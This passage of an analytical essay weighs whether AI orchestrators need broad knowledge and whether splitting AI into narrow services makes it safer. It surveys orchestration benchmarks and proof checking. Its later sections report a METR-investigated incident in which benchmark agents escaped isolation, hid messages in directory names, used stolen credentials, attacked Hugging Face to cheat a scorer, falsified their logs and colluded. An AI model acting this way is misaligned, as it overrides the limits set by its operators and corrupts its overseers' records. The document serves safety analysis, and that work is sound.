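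A proof checker such as Lean can confirm only the statement it is given. Suppose a customer wants a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, a famous unsolved problem. If the formal version has "odd" in place of "prime", the proof is trivial, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean will accept it. A person can notice the substitution without being able to solve either problem, but has to know what a prime number is and that the customer asked about primes. In research mathematics, the definitions alone can take years to learn.

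A formal proof may also differ from the written proof that it comes with. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with a simple exercise, which was to prove that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

They gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem is true and Lean correctly accepted the proof, but the written argument was wrong. A translator could likewise repair a sign error in a research paper without anyone noticing that the paper needed correcting.

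Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the proof that OpenAI announced in September for a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. At one point, the written paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives than the result has, while the closest Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

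How much this matters depends on what the orchestrator does with the proof. If it needs only the theorem, the Lean proof is enough, provided the formal statement matches the intended theorem. If it uses the paper's four-derivative bound in another calculation, it is relying on something Lean did not check.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical text in general, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Experts can still compare a particular paper with its code. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker that makes this easier by matching each lemma or step in a detailed written proof to a named piece of the formal proof. The matches are evidence that the two proofs correspond, but the reader still has to judge whether they do.

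Formal proof would help with only part of the solvent plant. A program could prove that a reactor design satisfies a set of equations for pressure and stress, but not that those equations describe the actual reactor. If the equations leave out corrosion, the proof doesn't cover it.

### Sorting work by how hard it is to check

How much an orchestrator needs to know to judge a specialist's work depends largely on what kind of check is available.

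| Available check | Examples | What the judge has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A program settles the matter | Formal proofs, software with good tests | Very little, if someone who knows the field wrote the statement or tests |
| The result soon succeeds or fails in use | A forecast of next week's sales, a reaction tried in the laboratory | What success looks like, and what else could have caused it |
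| A reader can check particular claims | Reactor designs, contracts, written proofs | Enough to follow an objection and confirm it, with a critic that knows more |
| Nothing settles it, even years later | Safety margins, research plans, long-term strategy | Nearly as much as the specialist, unless it trusts the specialist |

The experiments with judges mostly use work in the first row, because researchers need to know the right answer to score the judge. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will also help with work such as designing experiments, where correctness is hard to verify, but call this a hypothesis. Researchers therefore have the least evidence about the work on which an orchestrator would need the most help.

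People can sometimes make work easier to check. The solvent company could hang a strip of the proposed steel in the product stream for a few weeks and see whether it corrodes. The orchestrator could read the result with almost no knowledge of chemistry, but somebody would first have to suspect corrosion and suggest the test.

Running tests on a program can also give the wrong verdict if the tests are faulty. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, the arguments revealed that some tests didn't match the written instructions. The researchers audited the tasks and built a corrected version of the collection. A judge that could only run the original tests would have marked correct programs wrong, or wrong ones correct, with no sign of the error.

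## Dividing a task and combining the results

The third of Cohen and Levinthal's abilities is applying outside knowledge. An orchestrator does this when it turns its services' answers into a single plant design, and the result depends heavily on how it divided the job. In recent experiments, small trained models have directed much stronger ones and got better results than the stronger models alone. But in several of these experiments, the orchestrator divided the task very little or left another model to combine the results.

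### Which choices affect one another

Suppose the solvent plant can use either of two catalysts. The cheap one works only at a pressure of 100 bar, and the expensive one works at 30 bar (both figures are invented). A vessel needs thicker walls to hold a higher pressure, so suppose that its cost rises in proportion to the pressure.

| | Catalyst cost | Pressure | Vessel cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
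| Cheap catalyst | $2 million | 100 bar | $10 million | $12 million |
| Expensive catalyst | $5 million | 30 bar | $3 million | $8 million |

If the orchestrator asks the chemistry service for the cheapest catalyst and then asks the mechanical engineering service for a vessel to suit it, both answers will be correct, but the plant will cost $4 million more than necessary. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, treats combining results as a separate skill. It scores only the finished answer, so an orchestrator that accurately relays correct reports can still fail.

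With only two catalysts, the orchestrator could work out the full cost of using each, but trying every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of choices grows. A plant with ten choices and five options for each has 5¹⁰ possible designs, or about 9.8 million. If the orchestrator knows that the choices form five pairs, and that choices interact only within a pair, it has to compare just 5 × 5² = 125 combinations. Knowing which choices interact takes shallow knowledge of many fields. Even experts' knowledge of these interactions can be incomplete, as engine makers discovered with their gearboxes.

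### Small models against a larger one

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, tested how much the orchestrator matters compared with its sub-agents, the models it delegates to. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The orchestrator had 8 or 32 billion, and it could call on one sub-agent to search the web, one to write and run code, and one to read files. The sub-agents could not communicate with each other and wrote their results to a shared store that only the orchestrator read. The researchers could also set whether the orchestrator and each sub-agent wrote out their reasoning before acting.

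One of their benchmarks was GAIA, whose questions take several steps and often require tools, for example to search the web or analyse an attached spreadsheet. The table gives the 8B orchestrator's percentage scores with sub-agents of three sizes.

| | 1.7B sub-agents | 8B sub-agents | 32B sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator does not reason | 7.9 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| Orchestrator reasons | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 |

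The test had 165 questions, so each was worth 0.6 points. When the orchestrator used reasoning, switching to sub-agents nearly twenty times larger led to one more correct answer.

A single 32B model that reasoned and used the tools itself also scored 23.0. The 8B system did better than the 32B model on AIME, a mathematics competition (55.0 to 45.0), but slightly worse on GPQA's science questions (58.6 to 60.1) and on MuSiQue, which requires facts from several documents (14.0 to 15.0). Both did badly on Humanity's Last Exam.

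In their abstract, Żywot and colleagues attribute the system's performance mainly to the orchestrator's capacity. If capacity means size, their results give this little support. They report "only moderate gains" from moving to a 32B orchestrator, smaller than the gain from switching on reasoning in the 8B one. In one comparison, the larger orchestrator even did worse. With 8B sub-agents and reasoning switched on everywhere, the 32B orchestrator scored 21.2 and the 8B one scored 24.8. Chance could easily explain this difference of six questions, since the standard error of a score near 23 percent on 165 questions is

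√(0.23 × 0.77 / 165) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points

Any effect of the orchestrator's size was therefore too small for this test to detect reliably. Reasoning added 10 to 15 points. The abstract's claim is right only if "capacity" includes whether the orchestrator reasons.

Some of the benefits of reasoning were unrelated to subject knowledge. For example, when asked about a line in an online video, the orchestrator without reasoning tried fifteen times to call a video-analysis tool that the system did not have. With reasoning, it noticed that the tool was missing and found the line with one web search.

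On AIME and GPQA, however, the reasoning orchestrator mostly stopped delegating. Its tool calls fell to zero on AIME and from 72 to 5 on GPQA's 198 questions. Its win over the 32B model on AIME is therefore not evidence that dividing the work helped. Removing the shared store lowered the AIME score to 36.7, the same as the 8B model reasoning without tools or sub-agents, while removing the coding sub-agent raised the score to 60.0. The advantage seems to have come from how the system recorded the model's own steps.

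The sub-agents did matter on GAIA, where the score dropped to 13.3 without the web searcher and to 16.4 without the file reader. The orchestrator needed the information these tools could fetch, but the models operating them did not have to be large. The orchestrator also combined results badly at times. It sometimes had the right fact at the start but used a wrong one returned by a search, so related knowledge is of little use unless the orchestrator weighs it against what its services return.

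### Small orchestrators with strong workers

The sub-agents in that study were at most four times the orchestrator's size. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) used a much wider gap. Conductor is a 7B model that directs GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models. Before any work begins, it writes a full plan of up to five subtasks in ordinary language, assigning a worker to each and listing the earlier results that worker may read. The last worker's output is the final answer. Nielsen and colleagues trained Conductor on 960 problems, giving the highest reward to plans that led to a correct answer. It later gained little from unfamiliar workers in Wu and Lu's test.

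Conductor averaged 77.3 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8 percent for GPT-5, its best worker. Its advantage was larger when the researchers limited the workers to short answers and little reasoning, which made them less able to solve the problems alone. On the 2025 AIME problems, Conductor scored 66.7 percent under these limits, compared with 46.7 percent for the best workers. Without the limits, the scores were 93.3 and 90.8 percent.

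On hard programming problems, it also learned to have Gemini and Claude plan the solution and GPT-5 write the final code, which worked far better than having GPT-5 plan.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained a 3B version. It ended up choosing the same workers in the same proportions as the 7B version but scored lower on programming, which they attribute to the larger model's better instructions. Choosing a worker apparently takes less ability than telling it what to do. This fits the corrosion example, where the request reached the right service but didn't mention the acid. But a 7B model has both more general knowledge and more skill with language than a 3B model, so the comparison doesn't show which improved the instructions.

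*AOrchestra* tests a weak orchestrator more directly, replacing the orchestrator with Qwen3-8B while keeping Gemini 3 Flash as the worker. It also tests weaker workers under a strong orchestrator. The table gives some of the GAIA scores, in percent.

| Orchestrator | Worker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Flash, in a simple loop of reasoning and acting | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3 Flash | 57.0 |
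| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.6 |

The weak orchestrator, a small model, scored higher than Gemini working alone, and a strong orchestrator scored 23 points higher than the weak one. Fine-tuning the small model on about 2,000 examples of Gemini's orchestration closed half of that gap. A set that small probably taught the model little about the subjects of the questions, which suggests that much of the gap was due to skill at orchestrating. The fine-tuned model also made 56 percent more attempts, which explains part of the gain, and it cost nearly twice as much per task.

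The first row makes weak orchestrators look better than they are. When Gemini worked alone in OpenHands, a more elaborate agent framework, it scored 66.1 percent, well above the untrained 8B orchestrator and only slightly below the fine-tuned one. A company with a weak orchestrator might do better to give its strongest model the whole job and good tools.

The last row conflicts with Żywot and colleagues' finding that the sub-agents' size hardly matters. Replacing Gemini with Haiku as AOrchestra's worker lowered performance by 19 points, nearly as much as weakening the orchestrator. This is probably because AOrchestra hands over more work at a time. Its sub-agents could work for up to 50 steps, whereas Żywot and colleagues' answered one short request and stopped. Similarly, a solvent company can use a weaker chemistry service to look up a boiling point, but it needs a stronger one to produce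 a complete reaction route.

*MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7B model trained to direct copies of GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which filled the same role without that training. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, the 7B model scored 49.0 percent, Claude 38.0 and GPT-5 25.9. Training in orchestration mattered more than broad competence here, much as it did in the ToolOrchestra experiment, where GPT-5 delegated badly.

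The small model also won on AIME and GPQA, but without dividing the questions. Ke and colleagues allowed it at most one sub-agent on those tests, and it learned to hand over the whole question every time. The sub-agents used different methods, such as debating an answer or revising it, so the orchestrator mainly learned which method worked best. On GPQA it scored 65.2 percent, compared with 64.1 for the best single method. When it could divide the work, it beat the best single sub-agent by about 2.5 points, scoring 49.0 to 46.4 on HotpotQA and 11.0 to 8.6 on a set of hard web searches.

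Ke and colleagues also found that models trained to reason made worse orchestrators than models trained to follow instructions. This seems to contradict Żywot and colleagues' findings, but in both studies the reasoning models tended to do the work themselves. In Ke and colleagues' tests, they often solved the problem first, then delegated it to one simple sub-agent, even though the sub-agent was better at solving it. It makes sense for an orchestrator to do the work itself only when its sub-agents are no better at it. Broad knowledge could cause the same problem. An orchestrator that knows some chemistry might pick the catalyst itself when the chemistry service would have found a better one.

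### Who does the combining

Conductor and the orchestrator built by Ke and colleagues both write the full plan in advance, so neither reads any results before the work is finished. A much larger general model writes the final answer. Ke and colleagues' orchestrator, for example, ran three or four web searches in parallel and had another sub-agent combine the results. Nielsen and colleagues also built a version of Conductor that can read the answer and plan again, which raised its average score on three benchmarks from 61.9 to 63.0 percent.

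These results support a thin coordinator, but the system as a whole still needs broad knowledge. The solvent company could have a small orchestrator send every report to a general engineering model, which would probably notice the acid and the steel. That model would need the related knowledge that the orchestrator lacked, but it could have a bounded job and no say in which services to call next.

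An orchestrator that lets others combine the results must still decide what each worker sees. *AOrchestra* compared three ways of doing this on a sample of 50 GAIA tasks. Sub-agents solved 86 percent of the tasks when they received only an instruction, 84 percent when they received the orchestrator's whole history, and 96 percent when the orchestrator selected what was relevant. The difference is only five or six tasks, but it counts against simply sending every report to everyone. To select well in the solvent plant, the orchestrator would have had to recognize that the engineer needed the note about hydrogen chloride.

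### Jobs that are better left whole

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, asked when dividing a job is worthwhile. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving each arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In one arrangement, several agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In another, an orchestrator divided the job, read the results and could continue for several rounds. The table gives the change in average score relative to a single agent, so a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent counts as +80.8 percent.

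| Task | Answers joined without comparison | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | −1.2% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −50.3% |

On four of these five tasks, the orchestrator did better than simply joining the agents' results, which suggests that reading and comparing the results helps. But it clearly beat a single agent only on financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. On a sixth task, fixing real software, every way of using several agents did slightly worse than one agent.

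The Minecraft results include a clear case of bad division. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe and moving the stone to the crafting grid. For the same task, the orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe took no time, and every agent could already see the inventory. An orchestrator that knew a little more about the game might not have divided the task.

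Kim and colleagues also report that agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. The arrangements with several agents failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

The studies agree fairly well on when division helps. Ke and colleagues varied how the parts of a puzzle depended on one another, and found that several agents did no better than one on long chains of dependent steps. With stronger sub-agents, the advantage of using several also disappeared on most other kinds of puzzle. The exception was puzzles containing planted false information, where a single agent almost always failed and several agents did much better. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single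 agent could solve more than 45 percent of a task. Nielsen and colleagues still found small gains on benchmarks where the best worker scored above 90 percent. However, their tasks were self-contained questions, while Kim and colleagues' tasks required many actions in a changing environment, which gives coordination more chances to go wrong.

An orchestrator may need little knowledge of a field to decide whether to divide a job. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to measurements such as the number of tools and the amount of communication between agents. The formula predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations, although it explained only 37 percent of the variation in scores. An orchestrator could use such a formula to decide whether to divide a plant design, but it would still need to know which parts to separate. Separate services can research solvent prices and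 safety rules, but the catalyst, pressure, vessel and cost all depend on each other, so a single service might handle them best.

### A customer-support assistant in use

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb divided the work of its customer-support assistant. Previously, one model with 235 billion parameters decided what to do and wrote the reply. In the new system, an orchestrator model of the same class looks up information, identifies the relevant reservation, and decides whether to offer an action such as a refund or pass the customer to a person. A model with 80 billion parameters writes the reply and cannot change those decisions.

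Airbnb used the larger model as the orchestrator, the reverse of Conductor's design. It needed a smaller model for the replies because they are longer and must reach customers within about ten seconds. The choice doesn't show that a smaller orchestrator would have failed.

The researchers ran recorded conversations through both systems. When the old system picked out a reservation, it was the right one 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 89.1 percent for the new system. But the share of relevant reservations found fell from 75.2 to 67.3 percent. References to actions that didn't exist fell from 2.14 percent to zero, because the software rejects any action not on a list. This check requires no judgement from the orchestrator, but it can't catch a real action that is wrong for the customer.

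In a live trial, the share of replies that sent customers to a person fell from 5.60 to 3.08 percent, though the actual number of handoffs stayed about the same. The share of problems that customers solved without help rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −2 to +12, so there may have been no improvement.

The division also created new faults. The reply writer misattributed information about the customer 6.19 percent of the time, up from 0.12 percent, although some of these cases were only citation mismatches. Style ratings also fell. When the orchestrator passed on only the sources it had cited, the writer lost information such as why an action was unavailable. Zhao and colleagues changed the prompts, training and servers in the same migration, and do not claim to have isolated the effect of dividing the work.

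### Why these results do not measure breadth

None of these systems resembles a solvent company that coordinates specialists, because no sub-agent specialized in a field that its orchestrator had never learned about. Żywot and colleagues' sub-agents were search, coding and file tools run by models from the orchestrator's family. Ke and colleagues' sub-agents all used the same model. Conductor's workers came from different companies but were all general models.

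Copies of one model also tend to fail on the same tasks. In Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, 30 coding agents from one model family attempted the same 55 tasks. On 23 of the tasks, more than half of the agents failed, and on at least one, all 30 failed. An orchestrator can't correct a mistake by combining its workers' results if all of them make that mistake.

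The jobs were also short, with Conductor's plans averaging three steps, and most had a single right answer. A plant design involves hundreds of choices, and a bad choice may not cause trouble until much later. Interactions between fields matter more in this kind of design work, so short benchmarks probably understate how much an orchestrator needs to know.

None of these orchestrators, even the small ones, had narrow knowledge. Replacing Gemini with Qwen3-8B in AOrchestra made the orchestrator less knowledgeable, but also worse at reasoning and less practised with tools, so the resulting 23-point drop can't be divided among these causes.

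### An experiment that would separate breadth from reasoning

Researchers would need orchestrators that differ in what they know but not in how well they reason. They could train two models of the same size on equal amounts of text. One would learn from every field. For the other, they would replace the text on chemistry and materials science with more text on other subjects. Both models would then get the same training in reasoning and orchestration, on jobs that involve no chemistry.

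Each model would direct the same services, including a chemistry service with real expertise. The researchers would give them some jobs in which chemistry affects the other parts, such as designing the solvent plant, and some equally complicated jobs in which it does not, such as planning a delivery network. They would run every job with the orchestrator's reasoning switched on and off. The effect of breadth would be

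(B_c − N_c) − (B_o − N_o)

where

- B_c and N_c are the broad and narrow orchestrators' scores on the chemical jobs;
- B_o and N_o are their scores on the other jobs.

Subtracting the second difference corrects for any general harm from removing the text. These results are invented to show how the comparison would work.

| | Broad, chemical jobs | Narrow, chemical jobs | Broad, other jobs | Narrow, other jobs | Effect of breadth |
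|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 40 | 25 | 42 | 40 | 13 |
| Reasoning on | 65 | 61 | 66 | 64 | 2 |

Results like these would mean that reasoning had made up for most of the missing chemistry knowledge, perhaps because the orchestrator sent better queries to its chemistry service. If the effect instead stayed near 13 with reasoning on, the case for a broadly competent orchestrator would be much stronger than it is now.

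The researchers could also put chemistry back in stages, from school textbooks to research papers, to find out how much depth is enough. Other runs could give the narrow orchestrator a critic or a detailed request form. These runs should include interactions that the form's designers did not anticipate. For every failed job, the researchers should record whether the orchestrator divided the job badly, chose the wrong service, misread a report or combined the answers badly.

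Removing a field such as chemistry from a model's training data is expensive, and it is hard to do completely because facts about acids also appear in cookbooks and crime novels. A cheaper experiment would use an invented branch of chemistry, whose substances and rules no existing model has learned. The specialist would get the whole rulebook, and each orchestrator would get a different share of it. But a model may use a rule it has just read much more easily than one of the many facts it learned in training, so the experiment could make a little knowledge look more useful than it would be in practice.

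## Whether a broadly capable orchestrator cancels the safety gained by splitting

Even if an orchestrator needs working knowledge of every field it draws on, splitting capabilities among services might still make AI safer. Drexler expected four benefits from splitting (bounded tasks, limits at boundaries, visible exchanges and independent checks), and not all of them depend on the orchestrator lacking that knowledge.

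An incident in July 2026 bears on each of them. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent tries to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reconstructs how the agents cooperated.

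### Bounded tasks

A chemistry service asked to find a reaction route has a bounded task, however much its orchestrator knows. It is less clear whether the orchestrator's own job can be bounded. Drexler thinks it can, because he sees consulting users, selecting services, supplying them with resources and monitoring their quality as tasks of limited scope and duration.

Drexler emphasizes these limits because almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources and protect itself. Narrowing the subject doesn't prevent this. Drexler recalls a remark by AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine trying to play the best possible chess might convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. A deadline and a fixed budget should prevent such behavior, and *Framework for a Hypercapable World* claims that bounded tasks don't produce goals like acquiring resources or self-protection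 at all.

The ExploitGym agents are a serious problem for that claim. Each had one program to break into, one permitted method and a limited budget. Yet METR describes agents using login credentials they found exposed online, taking over a rented cloud machine for easier internet access, and gaining administrator access to OpenAI's software repository. They did this mostly to find a way to cheat the benchmark's scorer.

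Impossible tasks and large budgets probably both contributed. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Many agents had enough budget to run for days, so an agent with an impossible task could keep looking for other ways to pass. The solvent plant's orchestrator could face the same situation if the company demanded a return that no design can achieve. The company could reduce the danger by accepting "no design qualifies" as a good answer and by cutting the budget, but the orchestrator would then sometimes give up on a hard problem it could have solved.

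### Limits at boundaries

Developers can keep a company's bank passwords from a broadly capable orchestrator as easily as from a narrow one, because general knowledge doesn't include them.

But such limits work only if developers know about every channel through which information could enter. OpenAI's agents all installed software through the same repository, which wasn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. One agent noticed that it could create directories there with only the permissions for installing software, and it began writing messages in the directory names.

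Broad competence itself probably weakens the protection that splitting provides. A service limited to reaction routes would be unlikely to identify a software repository as a place to leave messages, while a general model can find many such uses for the things around it.

Restarting a service from the same saved state before every job, as Drexler proposed, has a similar gap because it clears the service's memory but not what the service has written elsewhere. In July, the agent that started the message board passed a file of its findings to another agent that had the same task and a larger budget. A restarted orchestrator could read notes that an earlier copy had left in the plant's project files, so developers would have to inspect or clear those too.

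### Visible exchanges

People can still log the requests of a broadly capable orchestrator, but reading the logs is difficult because there are so many. The July agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and someone who read one a minute would need 29 forty-hour weeks to read them.

METR's investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose copies took part in the attack. The investigators found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

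The July agents also worked on falsifying their own records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, though more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. A useful log therefore has to be kept where the orchestrator can't access it, and its readers need broader knowledge if the orchestrator is more broadly capable.

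Drexler also suggests restricting which kinds of service a system can call, which takes less work than reading everything. The food-production system in his example could be denied access to neurotoxin services. But such a restriction also blocks unusual, legitimate requests, and someone who knows the field has to decide which services to restrict.

### Independent checks and collusion

A critic can't protect anyone from a bad design if it colludes with the service that produced the design. Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile. His argument is about highly capable systems that answer questions, and he assumes that developers control what information each one gets. He lists five conditions that tend to disrupt collusion, but only one of them clearly held in July.

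| Condition that disrupts collusion | Did it hold among the July agents? |
|---|---|
| There are many participants | Yes, about 1,200 |
| Collusion fails unless everyone joins | No, the attack didn't need every agent |
| Participants differ in history and objectives | Mostly not: about 95 percent were copies of one model, and they had similar tasks |
| Each makes a single decision that others can't observe | No, they exchanged messages for days |
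| Participants don't share knowledge of their situation | No, the message board gave them this knowledge |

The incident therefore doesn't refute Drexler's argument as a whole, but it shows that large numbers give little protection without the other conditions. For example, suppose ten critics read a plant design with a dangerous fault, and each has a 20 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, at least one reports the fault 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If they are copies that always react the same way, the chance remains 20 percent. Real copies vary somewhat, so their chance would fall between these figures.

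The July agents did behave very much alike. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it. They often seemed to understand messages that gave almost no context, and METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar models doing similar work. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks. A developer who relies on competition between services can't assume that each copy will put its own score first.

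This evidence has limits. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, and the investigators didn't study why. One researcher said that the agents had been trained in ways that rewarded collaboration in certain cases, which might explain some of their behaviour. No agent was assigned to look for misconduct, so nobody tested whether the critics in Drexler's design, whose purpose is to find fault, would have reported the board.

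The incident provides even less evidence about narrow services built separately. Cooperation extended across two models, but both were general models from the same company. About 5 percent of the participants were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. A reaction-planning service and a stress-calculation service with different training might have no common aim and no way to understand each other's messages.

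Drexler also says that developers will naturally choose diverse systems because diversity improves the answers. That looks less certain now that copies of one general model fill so many roles, because separate services that run on the same model aren't very independent of each other.

### When knowledge, planning and authority meet

Splitting a system into specialized services adds the least safety when one component understands every field, plans over months and can call any service. Such an orchestrator with forty services differs little in practice from a general agent with forty tools. Ngo feared this kind of overseer, and making the specialists narrow does little to restrain it.

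A broadly capable orchestrator could divide a harmful plan into requests that each look ordinary. Limiting what each service sees would then help the orchestrator, because a purchasing service that sees only one order can't tell what the order is for. Even without an orchestrator, people can do harm by combining AI models that are each safe on their own. Critics are also weaker if the orchestrator chooses them, decides what they see and can ignore their objections. The system might be more dangerous than one general model, because the orchestrator can call on specialists that are better than it is at every part of the plan.

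The orchestrator could cause harm without ambitions of its own. According to METR, the July agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

But this argument depends on a single component having the knowledge, the long-term plans and the authority. Absorptive capacity is a reason to give that component the knowledge, but not the plans or the authority.

### A broad orchestrator with little power

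Developers could give an orchestrator all the knowledge it needs while withholding tools, lasting memory and standing goals.

Withholding tools from the orchestrator, as *AOrchestra* does, isn't enough if services carry out whatever the orchestrator asks. The July agents took instructions even from an equal. One agent with no official authority over the others sent out hundreds of assignments, and the investigators found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Services therefore need a rule about whose messages count as permission to act. For example, the solvent company's purchasing service could refuse any order without an engineer's digital signature.

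*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) recommends similar barriers for markets in which AI agents trade services. For example, an agent that runs code could reach another that has access to data only through a monitored gateway. A company could restrict a single general agent's tools in the same way, so much of this protection comes from withholding authority rather than from splitting capabilities.

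Approvals take time. If a plant needs 60 orders and each waits half a day for approval, approving them one after another takes 30 working days. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks also add computing costs, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but concede that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

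An orchestrator without lasting memory can't build up plans from one job to the next, but it also can't learn from its mistakes. If its first reactor corrodes, its second may corrode the same way. Drexler proposes gathering experience from many jobs and training later versions on it. Developers could then inspect the lessons before adding them, though the company would have to wait for the new version.

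It is easy to avoid giving an orchestrator a standing goal when its job is to design a plant, because the job ends when it delivers the design. It is harder when the job is to run the plant for twenty years. The company could divide those years into daily jobs, but if it starts the orchestrator every morning with the same instruction and yesterday's notes, it has effectively given the orchestrator a standing goal. To avoid this, a person would have to decide regularly what the plant's goals should be.

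### Dividing the orchestrator's own work

A company could also give planning, selecting services and judging results to different components. The planner then couldn't choose a lenient critic or approve its own plan.

This divides authority better than it divides knowledge, because the planner still has to know which choices affect one another, and the judge has to know enough to follow an objection about corrosion. The company might end up with three broad components instead of one, and it would have more handoffs where a note about hydrogen chloride could get lost. Kim and colleagues found that several agents can do much worse than one on jobs whose steps depend closely on each other.

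If all three components were copies of one model, they might also make the same mistakes or cooperate in unwanted ways. The company could use models from different developers, but some would then be weaker than the best one available.

### People as the generalists

People, rather than the orchestrator, could supply the broad competence. Drexler distinguishes between people who take part in the work, people who guide it by setting objectives, and people who monitor it so they can intervene. He argues that guidance and monitoring needn't slow the work, because they can happen outside its main loop. His argument is about basic research, which need not affect the world directly, and he says that applications raise different concerns.

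A solvent plant is an application, so engineers would have to approve some steps before they happened, but they couldn't check everything. If the design takes 5,000 exchanges between services and an engineer spends two minutes on each, reading them all takes 167 hours. If she spends half an hour on each of the 20 decisions with outside effects, she needs 10 hours, but she won't see a fault in the other exchanges unless someone points it out.

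The engineers then need related knowledge. No single engineer needs all of it, since Cohen and Levinthal allow a firm to spread its capacity among people whose knowledge overlaps. But the company has to keep paying chemists and metallurgists after AI services have taken over most of their work. Engine makers faced the same choice about gearboxes, and two of them saved money until they had to fit a gearbox to a new engine. Engineers who only approve designs may eventually lose the ability to reject one for a good reason, and the orchestrator would then be making the decisions even though people signed off on them.

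Advice can also be manipulative. Drexler points out that training an adviser to maximize good results rewards it for steering its client's decision. He proposes training it instead on how each option turns out if the client chooses it, so that it isn't rewarded for persuasion. He accepts that competition may still favour systems that produce appealing but harmful messages.

Tomašev and colleagues expect orchestration and verification to be the main human roles in a mature economy of AI agents. But they warn that a highly capable system might manipulate the people checking it, or send them more work than they can check. They also describe a reverse arrangement, in which AI agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow jobs such as physical work, so the people in the system aren't the generalists.

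### A generally capable group with no broad member

The main argument of *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that a group of specialized agents could be dangerous even without a broadly capable orchestrator. Tomašev and his Google DeepMind colleagues argue that AGI may first appear as a group of agents that each fall well short of it, which they call patchwork AGI. Each task would go to the agent with the best skills or tools for it, and agents could borrow or buy the skills they lacked. The researchers say it is "not inconceivable" that this could happen without a central orchestrator. If so, a developer could confirm that every agent was narrow and still miss that the group had become generally capable.

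A group of narrow AI services is not necessarily safe. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) similarly warns that checking each agent is not enough to assure the safety of the whole system.

The orchestrator still matters in their account. In their example, one agent produces a financial report by delegating the search, document reading and calculations, then combining the results. They also say a network could suddenly become a patchwork AGI if someone introduced a better orchestrator. Without an orchestrator, agents would still need some way to find out what each of them can do and whether its work is any good, though that knowledge could be spread across directories, tests and reputations.

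The paper doesn't report an experiment in which narrow agents became generally capable together. The July incident supports part of the hypothesis, because agents organized themselves and acquired coordinators that no developer had appointed. METR thinks the agents achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. But they were all general models already, so the incident doesn't show that narrow agents could do the same.

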